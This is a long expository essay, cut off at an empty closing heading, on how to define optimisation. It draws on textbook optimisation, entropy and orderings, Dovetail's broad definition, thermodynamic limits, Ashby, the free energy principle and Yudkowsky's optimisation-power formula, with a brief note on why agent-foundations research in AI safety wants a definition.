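# Defining optimisation: selection, control, and processes that make some outcomes more likely

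## What a definition of optimisation has to settle

In mathematics, optimisation means picking the best element from a set of allowed ones. The word is also used more widely, for processes in the world. Natural selection produces eyes and wings. Gradient descent, the procedure behind most modern machine learning, turns a useless program into a useful one through many small corrections. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, and builders turn a heap of timber into a house. People call all four optimisers, but it is hard to say what they have in common. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, says that optimisation has no accepted formal definition, and that people feel they "know it when they see it" but have found it difficult to define exactly. Alex Altair, who wrote Dovetail's pages on the subject, asks readers in *About this wiki* to take what the pages say about optimisation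 as opinion, since researchers in this field agree on very little.

### The textbook sense

In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe build an optimisation problem from three parts: a variable x, which someone has to choose; an objective function, which gives every x a number; and constraints, which rule out some values of x. They call an x that meets the constraints feasible. The aim is to find a feasible x that makes the objective as small as possible. Maximising an objective is equivalent to minimising its negative. The optimal value is the lowest value the objective reaches or approaches among feasible points.

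Suppose a gardener has 20 metres of fence and wants the largest possible rectangular bed. If one side is x metres long, the side next to it is 10 − x, and the area is x(10 − x). Any x between 0 and 10 is feasible. The area is 21 square metres at x = 3, 24 at x = 4 and 25 at x = 5, and it falls after that, so the best element is x = 5. If a path limits that side to 4 metres, x = 5 is no longer feasible and the best element is x = 4.

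This definition doesn't require anyone to look for the solution, which is x = 5 whether the gardener finds it by calculus, by walking about with a rope, or never. An optimisation algorithm is separate from the problem. Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), describes it as a program that outputs the solution to such a problem or an approximation to it. A program can therefore be an optimisation algorithm without ever reaching an optimum. Often only an approximation is available. Boyd and Vandenberghe answer "generally, no" to the question of whether these problems can be solved, but make an exception for convex problems, in which the objective and the inequality constraints never curve downwards. The local methods that train large neural networks look for a point that is better than its feasible neighbours, and they don't show how far that point is from the best one.

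Boyd and Vandenberghe also describe a looser use of the same mathematics, in which a scientist models something as if it were solving an optimisation problem. In these models, a person maximises expected utility, an organism maximises its reproductive success, a cell maximises its growth, and the currents in a circuit minimise total power. Boyd and Vandenberghe call all of these except the circuit "very crude models", but say they often work very well. This leaves open whether the organism itself is optimising anything, or whether the optimisation is only part of the biologist's model.

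### The sense at issue

Flint asks what connects a computer that solves an optimisation problem with a group of people who build a house. Skalse, in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), answers with a distinction. A computer that runs a linear program solver is an optimiser because it solves a computational problem. A human is an optimiser because humans reliably push their environment in a certain direction. (A related split, between selection and control, has a section of its own below.)

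The dispute is over the second sense, which Altair, in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), tries to convey by imagining a disinterested observer. The observer watches a person read a manual and drive to a shop for an oddly shaped piece of metal, neither of which looks remarkable. The person is repairing a tractor, and much later a huge quantity of corn grows nearby as a result. Altair's other main example is evolution, which has no target written down anywhere and no central controller, yet is plainly unlike ordinary chemistry on the surface of a planet.

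The gardener's problem came with its options and scoring. For evolution or the tractor, someone has to supply both or show how to derive them from the facts. The wider sense also involves a comparison with what would have happened without the process, which the textbook problem does not need. The width x = 5 is best whatever would have happened otherwise, but a finished house is striking partly because timber left alone does not turn into one. Any definition of the wider sense therefore needs a way to describe the possible results, their ranking, and their chances with and without the process.

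### The basic tools, with three coins

The outcome space for three coins on a table is the set of possible results, which has eight members, from HHH (all heads) to TTT (all tails). A probability distribution gives each outcome a number, and the numbers add up to 1. If someone tosses three fair coins, each outcome has probability 1/8. If someone turns every coin heads up by hand, HHH has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0.

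The baseline is the distribution that would hold without the optimisation one wants to measure. For a person who turns coins over, the natural baseline is a fair toss, but a different choice can change the probabilities considerably. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the baseline, called a default distribution, can be what one expects either if the agent does not act or if it takes some default action. If the coins already lie as TTT, the probability of TTT is 1 when nobody touches them, but 1/8 when the default action is to toss them.

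An ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better they are. Altair ranks the eight outcomes by number of heads, which gives four ranks. Any two outcomes must either tie, as HHT and THH do, or have one ranked above the other. The ranking must also be transitive: if A is below B and B is below C, then A is below C. "Better" here doesn't imply approval, and no mind has to hold the ranking. For a ball in a crater, Altair counts lower positions as better. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that a person's values are one kind of ordering among others.

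A utility function also assigns a number to each outcome, so the sizes of the gaps between outcomes have meaning. The two utility functions in this table rank the outcomes in the same order but have little else in common.

| Heads | Outcomes | Probability with a fair toss | Utility A | Utility B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 3/8 | 2 | 2 |
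| 3 | HHH | 1/8 | 3 | 100 |

Suppose someone can choose between two heads for certain and a gamble with equal chances of three heads or none. Under utility A, the sure thing is worth 2 and the gamble is worth 1.5 on average. Under utility B, the gamble is worth 50 on average. The ordering cannot settle the choice because it doesn't show how much the third head matters. Altair thinks a measure of optimisation needs only an ordering. Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), also starts from an ordering, but adds a utility function to grade a plan with uncertain results rather than a result that has already happened.

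Entropy, the last of the tools, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. Three fair coins have eight equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 3 bits, since three questions, asking whether each coin is heads, identify the outcome. The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results and changes the sign. For eight outcomes at 1/8 each, every term contributes 3/8 of a bit, for a total of 3 bits. If someone then turns the coins heads up but sometimes makes mistakes, so that HHH has probability 0.93 and the other seven outcomes have 0.01 each, the entropy drops to about 0.56 bits. If they never make mistakes, it is zero.

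Optimisation can't be equated with a fall in entropy, because a person who always leaves TTT on the table also brings the entropy to zero, and TTT is the worst result in the ordering above. The entropy also depends on the outcome space. Someone who records only the number of heads has four outcomes instead of eight, and a fair toss then has an entropy of about 1.8 bits, not 3. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty. Under the second law of thermodynamics, a bit of entropy must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Entropy has therefore fallen over the one variable people care about, but not over the full physical state.

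### The demands on a definition

A definition has to get the clear cases right. Altair lists test cases in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), including a computer that minimises a function, a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap, a gas at thermal equilibrium, biological evolution, humans, AI systems and the entire universe. A definition that left out humans or evolution would be of little use in this debate. Other cases are harder to classify. A bottle cap keeps water in one small place when it could otherwise spill anywhere. This tiny change narrows the future a great deal, yet, as *Defining optimization* acknowledges, hardly anyone would call a bottle cap an optimiser. Intuitions differ about the ball. Dovetail accepts the awkward conclusion that it is an optimiser, though a boring one.

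A definition also has to deal with trivial cases. Suppose the coins come up HTT, and someone then draws up an ordering with HTT at the top and declares that the table was optimising for HTT all along. The same trick works on any sequence of events. Dovetail compares it to the old observation that for any series of choices, there is some utility function that those choices maximise. Altair does not consider the trick fatal to the project, but he thinks a good definition must explain what is wrong with it. A loose enough definition counts almost every physical process as optimisation, so each rival account adds a condition meant to exclude such cases.

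Most people also want optimisation to come in degrees, but there are several scales for measuring it. Dovetail's *Optimization* lists how far up the ordering a system gets, how long the process lasts, how much disturbance it can survive, and how easily someone could redirect it to a different target. These scales can rank systems differently. Altair imagines a distant planet with a probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater and a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. The rocket hits a far smaller target, but it fails unless its parts are almost exactly right, whereas the probe would reach the bottom with nearly anything inside it. Which is the stronger optimiser therefore depends on the scale. Usage of the term "optimization power" also varies. Yudkowsky uses it for a number of bits, while Dovetail uses it for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

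The hardest thing to settle is what sort of property optimisation is. Suppose two people each leave HHH on the table, one by turning the coins over by hand and the other by a single lucky toss. If optimisation is a fact about what happened, both optimised equally, because the coins ended up the same way. Dovetail's glossary leans towards this reading, defining an optimising system as one whose path through its possible states goes up a given ordering. On this reading, optimisation can also be temporary. Altair finds this useful because in many physical systems every path eventually wanders over the whole range of states, so nothing stays optimised for ever.

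If optimisation is instead a fact about the system, identifying it requires asking what would have happened under other conditions. The person who turns coins gets HHH from every starting arrangement, while the person who tosses them gets it one time in eight. This comparison distinguishes the two cases, but it relies on claims about events that never took place.

On a third view, whether a process counts as optimisation depends partly on how we describe it. The LessWrong forum's page *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, calls optimisation "a viewpoint we take on a process". It is easier to predict that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will win a game than to predict his next move, so it is useful to think of him as aiming at a win. Thinking of a ball on a rugged mountain as aiming for the foot gives bad predictions, because the ball gets stuck in pits, so it is more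 useful to look at the slope underneath it. If this view is right, two observers who know different things could classify the same system differently without either being wrong. A forum user raised this question in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, and the reply was that it is still more or less an open research question.

A good definition might still not help anyone tell whether a particular system is optimising. *Defining optimization* separates the question of what makes a system an optimising one from the question of how anyone could find out. Dovetail wants practical tests as well as a definition, even if the tests have to be approximate.

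### Why agent foundations needs an answer

Much of this discussion has taken place on LessWrong, among people who work on agent foundations. This field attempts to find a mathematical account of what an agent is, in order to predict how agents will act and work out how to build safe ones. Altair compares the hope to what Newton did for moving bodies. The case that powerful AI is dangerous currently rests on conceptual arguments, and Dovetail's *Our research agenda* criticises these for giving little precise guidance on how to proceed safely.

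Many such arguments have one premise about what "an optimiser" will do and another that some future system will be one. They are valid only if "optimiser" means the same thing in both. According to a reader's summary of his post, Skalse says that people in AI safety often conflate his two senses. A linear program solver is an optimiser in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that it will try to change anything outside the computer.

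Mathematical versions of these arguments face the same difficulty in a sharper form. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. It defines an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, the value that the best possible policy could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) lists critics who think the theorems' results depend mainly on the assumed distribution of reward functions. The same paper objects that the measure confuses control with luck, since a state scores highly if the agent receives a large reward there whatever it does. Its own requirements for a measure of power include "steering not luck" and not depending on any such assumed distribution. A definition of optimisation could equally be required to separate steering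 from luck, and the lucky coin-tosser is a small example of why. Whatever measure is used, the theorems concern policies that are optimal by stipulation, and whether a trained program has anything close to such a policy is a separate question.

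## The broadest definition: any process that makes some outcomes more likely

Evolution, gradient descent, thermostats and builders all make some outcomes more likely than others. In *Optimization*, Dovetail summarises this idea by saying that optimisation "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space", where the state space is the set of all the conditions a system could be in.

### Why leave the definition so broad

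A definition of optimisation that required a mind or a plan would exclude natural selection, the process that produced eyes. Dovetail requires only that a system's state move up an ordering over time. *Order-theoretic optimization* warns against assuming that such a system contains an optimiser, since there may be "no one" to say which states are better.

With a broad definition, people also don't have to decide which part of a system does the optimising. When a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a crater, one could attribute the optimisation to the ball, the rock or gravity, and there is no obvious way to choose. Dovetail calls the whole arrangement an "optimizing system". It keeps "optimizer" for cases where the states have some notion of location, so that it may be possible to trace the optimisation to a particular region.

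Altair's other reason is mathematical. His definition orders states and moments in time, and neither ordering needs numbers. For time, it requires only that one of any two moments comes first. A theorem that needs so few assumptions holds for every system that meets them, whatever the system is made of, and there are fewer assumptions to check when applying it to a real system.

On this view, agents are a special subclass of optimising systems. Altair expects the dangerous AI systems to be agents, but he wants to understand the larger and simpler class first, so he does not mind that his definition includes balls in craters and probably solar flares. The bottom of the crater is an attractor, a set of states towards which a system tends from a range of starting points. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that most attempts at a definition will count any path towards an attractor as optimisation,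 even in extremely simple systems, and Dovetail counts all such paths.

It is hard to find anything that the definition "any process that makes some outcomes more likely" excludes. The word "animal" is also broad, and zoologists don't mind that it covers both sponges and chimpanzees, but it does exclude rocks and trees.

### Some outcome always becomes more likely

If a system has a finite number of possible states, any process that changes their probabilities makes at least one outcome more likely. Let p be the probability distribution over the states before the process runs, and q the distribution afterwards. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the differences q − p add up to 0. If the distribution changes, some difference is not zero, so at least one must be positive for the sum to be 0. The same proof works if p is the baseline and q is the distribution with the process at work.

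Two small systems show how little the definition requires. In the first, state A leads to B, B to C, C to D, and D to itself. Suppose all four states are equally likely at the start.

| Steps taken | A | B | C | D | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would accept this as at least a toy version of optimisation, because the system ends in D wherever it began. The second system differs only in that D leads back to A, so the states form a cycle. Suppose it starts in A with probability 0.7 and in each of the others with probability 0.1. After one step, the probability of B has risen from 0.1 to 0.7. C is the most likely state after two steps and D after three, and after four steps the distribution is back where it started. The entropy stays at about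 1.36 bits. The system never settles and the range of likely states never narrows, but it meets the definition because its first step made B seven times more likely.

The broadest definition also includes processes that only create disorder. An earthquake counts as optimisation because it makes rubble more likely. Similarly, if a coin lies heads up and someone shakes the table hard, the probability of tails rises from 0 to 1/2 and the entropy rises from 0 bits to 1.

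A system avoids counting as an optimising process under this definition only if it starts with a stationary distribution, which is one that the process leaves unchanged. For the cycle, this is a probability of 1/4 for every state. For the funnel, it is certainty that the system is already in D. Unless nothing in a system ever moves, whether it counts therefore depends on the starting distribution and not on how the system works. This is odd if the probabilities describe what somebody knows, because two people watching the same cycle could then classify it differently. Someone who is fairly sure that it started in A would have to call it an optimising process, while someone who has no idea where it started would not.

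Altair's ordering excludes a little more. A full lap of the cycle cannot go up an ordering at every step, because A would rank below B, B below C, C below D and D below A, which puts A below itself. But the first three steps go up the ordering that ranks the states A, B, C, D from lowest to highest. Any path that never returns to an earlier state goes up an ordering too, the one that ranks states higher the later the system reaches them.

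The claim that a process makes some outcome more likely is almost empty, because it doesn't specify which outcome. The claim that a process makes D more likely has content, since from a uniform start it is true of the funnel and false of the cycle. Altair treats the ordering as an input to his definition, so on his account a system optimises for a given ordering, much as a person is taller than a given other person. He can therefore accept that every changing system optimises for something. But his definition then gives no plain yes or no answer to whether a system is an optimiser, and arguments about AI often assume that there is one.

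### Targets chosen afterwards

Naming an ordering helps only if people cannot pick it to fit the result, as someone could in the earlier case of HTT and the three coins. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 30 times and then puts whatever string came up at the top of an ordering. The probability of that exact string is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a score equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least this well, which gives the tosses 30 bits. Any other string would also have scored 30 bits if it had come up and been put at the top, so this method guarantees a high score.

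The order of events matters here. If someone had written down the same string before the first toss, a match would be excellent evidence of a trick, since a fair coin produces that string about once in a billion attempts. Thirty heads in a row would look suspicious even if nobody had predicted it, because "all heads" is a short description. One proposed correction for targets chosen afterwards is to penalise longer descriptions.

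This problem also undermines the defence of the broad definition that everything may optimise a little but humans do it far more than balls. Dovetail notes that an ordering alone cannot show which of two systems optimises more strongly, and that a comparison would typically also need a probability measure or a utility function. But the coin's 30 bits came from probabilities, so a high score separates people from coins only after someone has fixed the target on independent grounds.

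Even if the target must be named in advance, the definition covers a great deal. It includes a ball rolling into a crater, since a geologist can name the bottom as the target before anyone releases the ball, and the ball will still end up there.

### What physics adds

Funnels seem to be common in nature, but the basic laws of mechanics don't allow them in a complete isolated system. Those laws are reversible, meaning that one could in principle always work out the past from the present, so two different complete states never lead to the same later state. The cycle obeys this rule, but the funnel breaks it because both C and D lead to D.

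The corresponding result for continuous systems is Liouville's theorem. The complete state of a mechanical system consists of the position q and momentum p of each part (p no longer stands for probability), so each state is a point in a space with all these quantities as its axes. The energy H, a function of the positions and momenta, determines how the point moves. Position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and momentum at the rate −∂H/∂q.

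*Liouville's theorem and the second law* derives the theorem from these two equations. Suppose a tiny rectangle of states has sides dq and dp. After a very short time dt, the first side becomes dq(1 + c dt) and the second becomes dp(1 − c dt), where c is the mixed derivative ∂²H/∂p∂q. The two changes cancel in the product of the sides, apart from a term in dt² that vanishes as dt shrinks, so the rectangle gets longer in one direction and thinner in the other but keeps its area. The argument extends to other shapes and any number of dimensions, so a region of states keeps its volume however much its shape changes.

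This limits any process that works reliably. *Jaynes on Entropy*, a note on an argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, considers a machine that must take every state fitting description A to some state fitting description B. All the states in A have to fit inside B afterwards, so the volume of B cannot be smaller than that of A. Suppose A is "timber, builders and everything around them in the morning" and B is "a finished house and everything around it in the evening". The timber has far fewer arrangements open to it in B, so something else must have more.

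Suppose the four-state system also has a memory, which starts out blank. The process moves the system to D and records in memory whether it came from A, B, C or D. The system's entropy falls from 2 bits to 0, so the process looks like a perfect funnel to anyone who observes only the system. The memory's entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits. Because the four starting situations lead to four different final ones, the whole process is reversible and the total entropy stays at 2 bits.

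Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, describes three ways an agent can narrow the range of states that part of the world can be in. One is to store information about the earlier state in memory. His example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and shuts a small door so that gas particles collect on the right side of a box. A particle on the right may have started there or come through the door, and the demon has to remember which because the final arrangement of the gas doesn't show it. An agent can also release waste heat, which spreads the entropy into the surroundings.

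The remaining way is to use information the agent already has. If the memory holds a correct copy of the system's state, the agent can use it to move the system to D without adding entropy anywhere else. Before the move, the system and the memory have 2 bits of entropy each, but the pair also has only 2 because they match. Afterwards, the system has none and the memory still has 2. They are no longer correlated, so the agent cannot do this again without new information.

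A memory eventually fills up, and clearing it releases heat. Erasing a bit sets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. This halves the number of possible states of the cell, so the number of possible states of its surroundings must at least double. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that, at temperature T, this releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Clearing the 2-bit memory releases at least 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and clearing a record of 30 coin tosses releases at least 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

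These results rule out a literal reading of Dovetail's one-line version. As with Yudkowsky's switch, only some chosen variables, such as the positions of the timber, can narrow to a smaller range of values, and others must spread over a wider range to compensate. Even the ball in the crater settles only because friction turns its motion into heat, which spreads into the rock and the air.

But optimisation in this broad sense is still physically common. A pond that freezes overnight narrows its own range of states by warming the air, though hardly anyone thinks the pond achieved something. The amount of heat released doesn't separate impressive cases from dull ones either. A one-kilogram ball that comes to rest a metre lower releases nearly 10 joules, over 10²¹ times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit.

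Daniel C prefers algorithmic entropy because he thinks it would at least make the result independent of the observer. He argues that a demon's capacity to sort gas depends on how much free memory it has, which an outsider's beliefs cannot change. Algorithmic entropy is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the state. It is defined for a single state and needs no probability distribution, although it depends somewhat on the choice of computer. It would help with the disagreement between the two people about the cycle, but somebody would still have to specify in which part of the world entropy should decrease.

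### Least action

Physics has an older way of describing nearly everything as optimisation. In classical mechanics, each possible path of an object has an action, which is the object's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the time the path takes. According to the principle of least action, small changes to the real path that keep the same start and finish make no difference to the action to first order. This is true of a path with the least action among nearby paths, but also of some paths that are not minima.

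Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it two seconds later. If gravity is rounded to 10 metres per second squared, the ball rises 5 metres and the action is about −33 joule-seconds. The action would be higher, at −25, if the ball followed a curve of the same shape but half or one and a half times the height, and higher still, at 0, if it stayed in the hand or rose twice as high.

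However, nothing compares those paths. Newton's laws give the same motion from one moment to the next without reference to any alternatives. The principle also does not favour any particular result, because a ball that lands in the hand and a ball that breaks a window both follow paths of stationary action. The systems to which the principle applies in this form obey Liouville's theorem, so their complete states never converge. A process can therefore satisfy an optimisation principle exactly without tending towards any particular outcome.

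### Ashby's selecting machines

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came very close to the broad definition in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962). He starts from the claim that systems in general go to equilibrium, a state they then stay in. Most states are not equilibria, so a system that reaches one has gone from a larger number of states to a smaller number. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his conclusion that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". By "selection" Ashby means only that the system leaves some states and stays in another, without any trial of alternatives.

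The four-state funnel fits Ashby's description, with D as the equilibrium, but the cycle doesn't because it has no equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi objects more generally in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that some chaotic mechanical systems wander over essentially their whole state space and never settle. He still thinks Ashby's idea has merit, and would like to rework the theory with attractors in place of equilibria. That would make the theory more accurate, but it would still cover the ball in the crater.

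Ashby thought some selecting systems were more interesting than others. Shalizi quotes Ashby's summary of *Design for a Brain*, which moves from equilibria in general to forms that are harder and harder to disrupt. Some produce copies of themselves, others have parts that work together against disturbance, and learning organisms can adapt to conditions that change from one generation to the next. Altair's plan is similar, with a very wide class at the bottom and agents near the top. In both cases, the systems people care about are identified more by the added conditions than by the broad definition.

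Ashby also argues in the 1962 paper that, strictly speaking, no system is self-organising. He takes a system's organisation to be the rule that turns its present state into its next one, and he asks whether a system could change that rule by itself. If the rule seems to vary with the state, the true rule is a larger one that covers all the cases, and it has not changed. If an outside input changes the rule, the system has not organised itself. Including the source of the input in the system only brings the first problem back. Shalizi doubts that most people use "self-organising" in Ashby's strict sense. Ashby's other argument makes every machine that settles a selector, so if both arguments hold, neither "selector" nor "self-organiser" is much help in telling machines apart.

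In a handout from 1961, Ashby gave a more usable test based on redundancy, the fraction by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum for its number of states. He counted a rise in redundancy as organisation only if it came from a fall in entropy, not from someone redefining the system to have more states. For example, four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, which is the maximum for four states. If an observer adds four states that never occur, the maximum becomes 3 bits and the redundancy rises from zero to a third, although nothing in the world has changed. Ashby's condition excludes this case, and any definition that relies on a "smaller region" of outcomes needs a similar safeguard.

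### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the most elaborate version of the same idea. People have presented it as a theory of the brain and of how living things hold themselves together. Andrews (2021) sets out the reasoning in *The math is not the territory*. A modeller first separates a system from everything else with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that stands between the inside and the outside. Unopposed, random disturbances would soon scatter the system's states, and it would stop being a distinct thing. If the system lasts, some other flow must counter them, and the system has a steady distribution over its states.

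We can write part of that flow as a climb towards more probable states. The surprisal of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the climb lowers surprisal. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal that statisticians use when surprisal is too hard to calculate exactly. The free energy principle is that whatever persists behaves as if it were keeping its free energy low.

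A simple case shows why critics find this empty. Suppose a spring-like force −kx pulls a variable x towards zero while random noise of strength D jostles it. The long-run probability density of x is proportional to exp(−kx²/2D). The logarithm of this density has slope −kx/D, so the force is exactly D times the slope. The variable therefore always drifts towards more probable states, but the drift is what makes those states more probable. Any other force that let x settle into a steady distribution would match the slope of its own log-density just as exactly. As with the 30 coin tosses, the target comes from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

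*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and reports that its supporters, including Friston, widely accept this. The essay adds that any proven theorem is a tautology in the same sense. A piece of mathematics is therefore not flawed for being a tautology, but a tautology cannot by itself explain why brains or bacteria differ from a weight on a spring.

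Andrews thinks both sides mostly misunderstand what they are arguing about. On her account, a scientific model has a mathematical structure and an interpretation that links it to the world. Alfred Lotka published equations in 1910 to describe chemical reactions, and in 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent ones to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had flourished when the First World War stopped most fishing. It makes sense to ask whether the equations describe the fish correctly, but not whether the equations alone are true. Andrews regards the free energy principle as a structure of this kind, so she thinks it is a mistake to demand that it be falsifiable or to treat it as a discovery about nature. Variational free energy, for instance, is a statistical quantity, not the physical free energy it resembles.

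Defenders of the free energy principle differ over how much of this to concede. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reject the charge that its users confuse a model with the thing it represents, in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. In *Response to Karl Friston*, Michael Kirchhoff compares the principle to Galileo's law that a ball which rolls down one slope will climb to the same height on another. That law is valid in an idealised model, and Kirchhoff thinks being in the same position does not discredit the principle.

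Andrews's distinction applies well to the broad definition of optimisation. An ordering, a state space and a pair of distributions form a structure that fits almost any process. Whether a particular ordering and baseline describe a particular process is a factual question, and the answer may be no. On this reading, the broad definition is a language for stating claims about optimisation, not a way to separate optimisers from everything else.

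Anyone who wants to distinguish optimisers from other processes has to add a condition to this definition. Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* introduces a philosopher who finds the free energy principle inadequate as an account of life and prefers constraint closure, in which the parts of an organism maintain the conditions that the other parts depend on. For optimisation, one could fix the ordering of outcomes in advance and require a result that would be improbable by chance, or require the system to reach its target from many starting points and despite disturbances. One could also require it to respond to what it observes, to contain a mechanism that generates and scores options, or to behave in a way that a goal explains better than a description of its parts does.

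## Optimisation as reaching an outcome that is unlikely by chance

Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal, first set out in the post *Optimization*, adds improbability to the broad definition. Any process makes some outcome more likely, but few processes reach a good result that would almost never occur without them. His example is a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements is a vehicle. Shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would almost always leave a car without air conditioning. The Corolla isn't optimal, since some arrangements would be faster or safer, but Yudkowsky calls it optimised because arrangements at least as good make up a tiny fraction of the total.

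The improbability of rabbits is a good reason to look for an optimisation process, and natural selection is such a process because it keeps useful accidents and builds on them for billions of years. Listeners often tell Yudkowsky that creationists argue in the same way, since nobody could shake a box of atoms and get a rabbit. He agrees that shaking the box wouldn't produce one, but he thinks creationists overlook natural selection.

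### The formula

The proposal needs an ordering of the outcomes and a measure, which gives the share of the outcome space that any group of outcomes takes up. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting them will do. One then finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the actual result and converts it to bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here OP is optimisation power, x is the result, and P is the baseline probability (a later section covers how to choose a baseline). In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, eight equally likely outcomes are ranked without ties, and the result is the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the probability of doing at least this well by chance is a quarter, and the result scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each further bit halves the probability, so 20 bits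 corresponds to about one in a million. Ties lower the score. If the outcomes of three coin flips are ranked by number of heads, getting two heads scores only 1 bit, because four of the eight outcomes are at least as good.

Scores for independent tasks add up, so a machine that solves two separate 3-bit puzzles scores 6 bits. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found this odd, since a machine doesn't get stronger when someone runs it twice. The commenter suggested measuring the optimisation a system has exerted so far by its total score, and the system's power by the average score over the results it tends to produce. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the same kind of average.

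The average also helps to distinguish steering from luck. A single lucky toss that gives HHH scores 3 bits, the same as if someone had turned the coins over by hand. But someone who turns them over and gets HHH with probability 0.93, and each other outcome with probability 0.01, averages 2.83 bits, while someone who only tosses the coins averages 0.82. The average for tossing is above zero because a toss can score up to 3 bits but never less than 0.

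### Where the disorder goes

Yudkowsky calls the score a kind of negentropy, or negative entropy, relative to an ordering. It can rise without breaking the second law of thermodynamics because most orderings depend on very little of the physical state. For example, if a switch decides whether the world is saved, people care about the switch's position, not the photon of waste heat released by flipping it.

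Suppose somebody thought a stray photon exactly as bad as a wrong switch. At first there is no photon, and the switch is equally likely to be right or wrong, so there is either no fault or one fault. Because the basic laws of physics are reversible, these two starting situations must lead to different final ones. If the switch ends up right in both, they must differ in some other way, in this case by whether there is a photon. There is therefore still either no fault or one fault, with the same probabilities as before. This person has only swapped the risk of a wrong switch for an equal risk of a stray photon, while someone who ignores photons has gained one bit of optimisation.

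Yudkowsky argues that the second law of thermodynamics would make optimisation impossible if preferences did not divide the world into variables that matter and variables that can absorb the disorder. He calls preferences without this division "maxentropy preferences", and compares having them in an orderly universe to having orderly preferences in a completely disordered universe.

Physics doesn't determine where the division falls. One commenter asked whether a different mind that cared only about the photon might see the same event and conclude that a photon-maker had hit the switch by accident. On Yudkowsky's account, that mind would be using a different ordering of outcomes, and its score would be correct for that ordering.

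### Trials and effort

The formula ignores how a process found its result. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* objected that if trials, time and resources are unlimited, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option. Blind search gains bits slowly. If someone draws a thousand options at random from a large space and keeps the best, the result scores about 11 bits on average. A million draws raise this only to about 21. Yudkowsky notes that matching a Shakespeare play by randomly reordering the letters in a book would take far more than a trillion tries. But a searcher with no limits would eventually find a match, and the formula would give it the full score.

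Yudkowsky deliberately leaves effort out of his measure of optimisation power. He would measure intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. By this standard, evolution has high optimisation power but low intelligence, because human engineers need far less time and material than a global ecosystem of millions of species.

Others think the measure already accounts for resources. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure described an AI that will be smashed in a year unless it produces something. If it relies on exhaustive search, it will achieve nothing in time and score zero. A critic replied that the same search would then score differently after ten minutes than after ten years. The defender accepted this because the score applies to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and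 not to an abstract algorithm.

Even for a whole system, the score can be a poor guide to difficulty. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require a file of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two files qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the file must play as a pleasant song. Far more files qualify, so success scores lower, even though composing a song is much harder than the first task, which takes only a few lines of code.

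Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people immediately think of a short program that solves it. Someone who could only submit random files and learn whether each one passed would find it harder than the second. He treats impressiveness as a separate, more complicated idea that depends on how humans search. To the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, all its wins together are no more impressive than writing the program, but the machine still has to find good moves in every game.

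A comment on Armstrong's post gives a comparison that is harder to explain by what people happen to notice. Suppose one task is to find the 300-digit binary number y for which x + y = z. Another is to find the only true-or-false settings of 300 variables that make a logical formula true. Each answer is one of 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, so both score 300 bits. Subtraction solves the first task at once, but nobody knows a fast method that solves every problem of the second kind. Optimisation power therefore measures how rare a success is, and comparing the sophistication of two algorithms requires a different measure.

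### Hard to find or worth finding

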